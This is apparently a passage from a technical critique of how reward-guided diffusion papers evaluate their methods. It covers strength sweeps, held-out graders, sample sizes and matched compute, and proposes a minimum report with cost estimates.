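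The survey's text and tables sometimes disagree. The text gives the number of papers with strength sweeps as four in one place and three in another, while both relevant tables mark four. According to the text, most papers used 1,000 to 2,048 images, but the table lists six in that range, six with more and five that gave no number. The text also counts "at least" four papers with a high risk of circular evaluation, while the table lists five.

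Lee and Lee conclude that no paper combined a strength sweep with metrics that can detect a departure from the data manifold. Two of the attention papers reported precision and recall as well as a sweep, so the conclusion holds only if neither paper measured precision and recall across its sweep.

The survey also supports the case for Child FID, a metric Lee and Lee introduce in the same study. Because the metric was new, none of the earlier papers had used it. Lee and Lee sometimes rate their own work generously. They say they meet the 50,000-image standard, although their bird experiment used 9,152 images per setting, and they mark down a paper that used 30,000. They rate their own risk of circular evaluation as low, but in the style experiment they used one CLIP model to guide the images and another to measure style distance. These points don't undermine the main finding, because readers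 can easily check the missing sweeps and small samples in the earlier papers.

### Practice in newer papers

Newer papers are better in some respects. This table lists the practices behind MIRA, SES and DiffRGD:

| Practice | MIRA | SES | DiffRGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Its own penalty weight | Search budget, from 200 to 1,000 evaluations | Four strengths each for DiffRGD and DSG, on one task |
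| Independent grader | GPT-4o | The four rewards that did not guide the search | FID and KID for realism; none for the guided property |
| Sample size | 45 prompts and 5 seeds in the main test | 200 prompts and 5 seeds | 100 to 150 images |
| Matched computation | Equal time in one experiment | Equal number of reward evaluations | Equal sampling steps, but not equal time |
| Human ratings | 100 people, with 50 images | None | None |

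None of the three papers plots the reward of an unrestrained baseline against realism over a range of strengths. Zhai and colleagues come close by plotting DNO's drift as optimization proceeds. They could have produced a baseline curve without generating more images by pairing each drift value with the reward at the same round. Ye and colleagues plot reward against the variety of the images at ten budgets. This plot is useful for comparing search methods but doesn't measure realism.

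The studies of two other recent methods, Direct Trajectory Optimization and Null-TTA, include a stronger check on the reward because both held out ImageReward. Their ablations vary the remedy instead of the baseline. The Direct Trajectory Optimization study also compares ten rounds of gradient ascent with best-of-10, although a round of gradient ascent and a new image may take different amounts of time.

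### A minimum report

A reader could compute the gain at matched reward from a fairly short report:

1. The mean reward and distance from the reference set for the unguided model, for plain guidance at six strengths and for the remedy at six settings, with standard errors.
2. The prompts, seeds, number of sampling steps, and time and memory per image for each method.
3. The number of settings tried for each method, and the separate prompts used to choose among them.
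4. Precision, recall and the score of at least one held-out reward from a different family, computed on the same images.
5. Human ratings of realism at one matched reward.

The guidance strengths should be spaced so that the resulting rewards are roughly evenly spaced, with extra points where the curve is steep. Wide gaps can exaggerate a remedy's gain. In the earlier Gaussian example, plain guidance has a KL of 1.115 nats at a reward of −0.78. A straight line between its results at rewards of −1.93 and −0.24 would put the KL at about 1.57, making the remedy's gain appear to be 0.46 nats instead of 0.01. This happens whenever the curve bends upward, because a straight line between two of its points lies above it. Running plain guidance again at a strength that matches the remedy's reward avoids the error.

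### What it would cost

The 13 settings in the first item would need 130,000 images at 10,000 each. FID varies by roughly 0.1 between samples of 10,000 images, so a gain of about 0.3 would be detectable. For comparison, Lee and Lee generated about 366,000 images for their main bird experiment, which had 40 settings.

At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured for guiding faces, DiffRGD's six settings would take 275 hours on one graphics card. If plain guidance takes as long as DSG, its six strengths would take about 75 hours. Giving plain guidance the same time per image as DiffRGD would bring the total for both methods to 550 hours, or about three days on eight cards.

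The other measurements need few new images. Held-out rewards, precision and recall can be computed on the same images. If the unguided set has ten images for each of 1,000 prompts, choosing the best image for each prompt gives a best-of-10 baseline without generating any more. For the human ratings, 400 people could each judge one pair from a different prompt, for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

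A study without the compute for full curves could tune plain guidance until its reward matches the remedy's, using a few hundred images per attempt, and then generate 10,000 images with each method. This takes a little over 20,000 images but measures the gain at only one reward level. Repeating it at low, medium and high reward levels would take about 60,000 images and would show whether the gain depends on guidance strength.

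Noise optimization is much slower. At 5 minutes per image, 10,000 images would take 833 hours for each method. But each run passes through a range of rewards, so saving the image every few rounds gives a whole curve from one set of runs. With 1,000 images and CMMD, which does not have FID's small-sample bias, curves for both DNO and MIRA would take about 170 hours in total.
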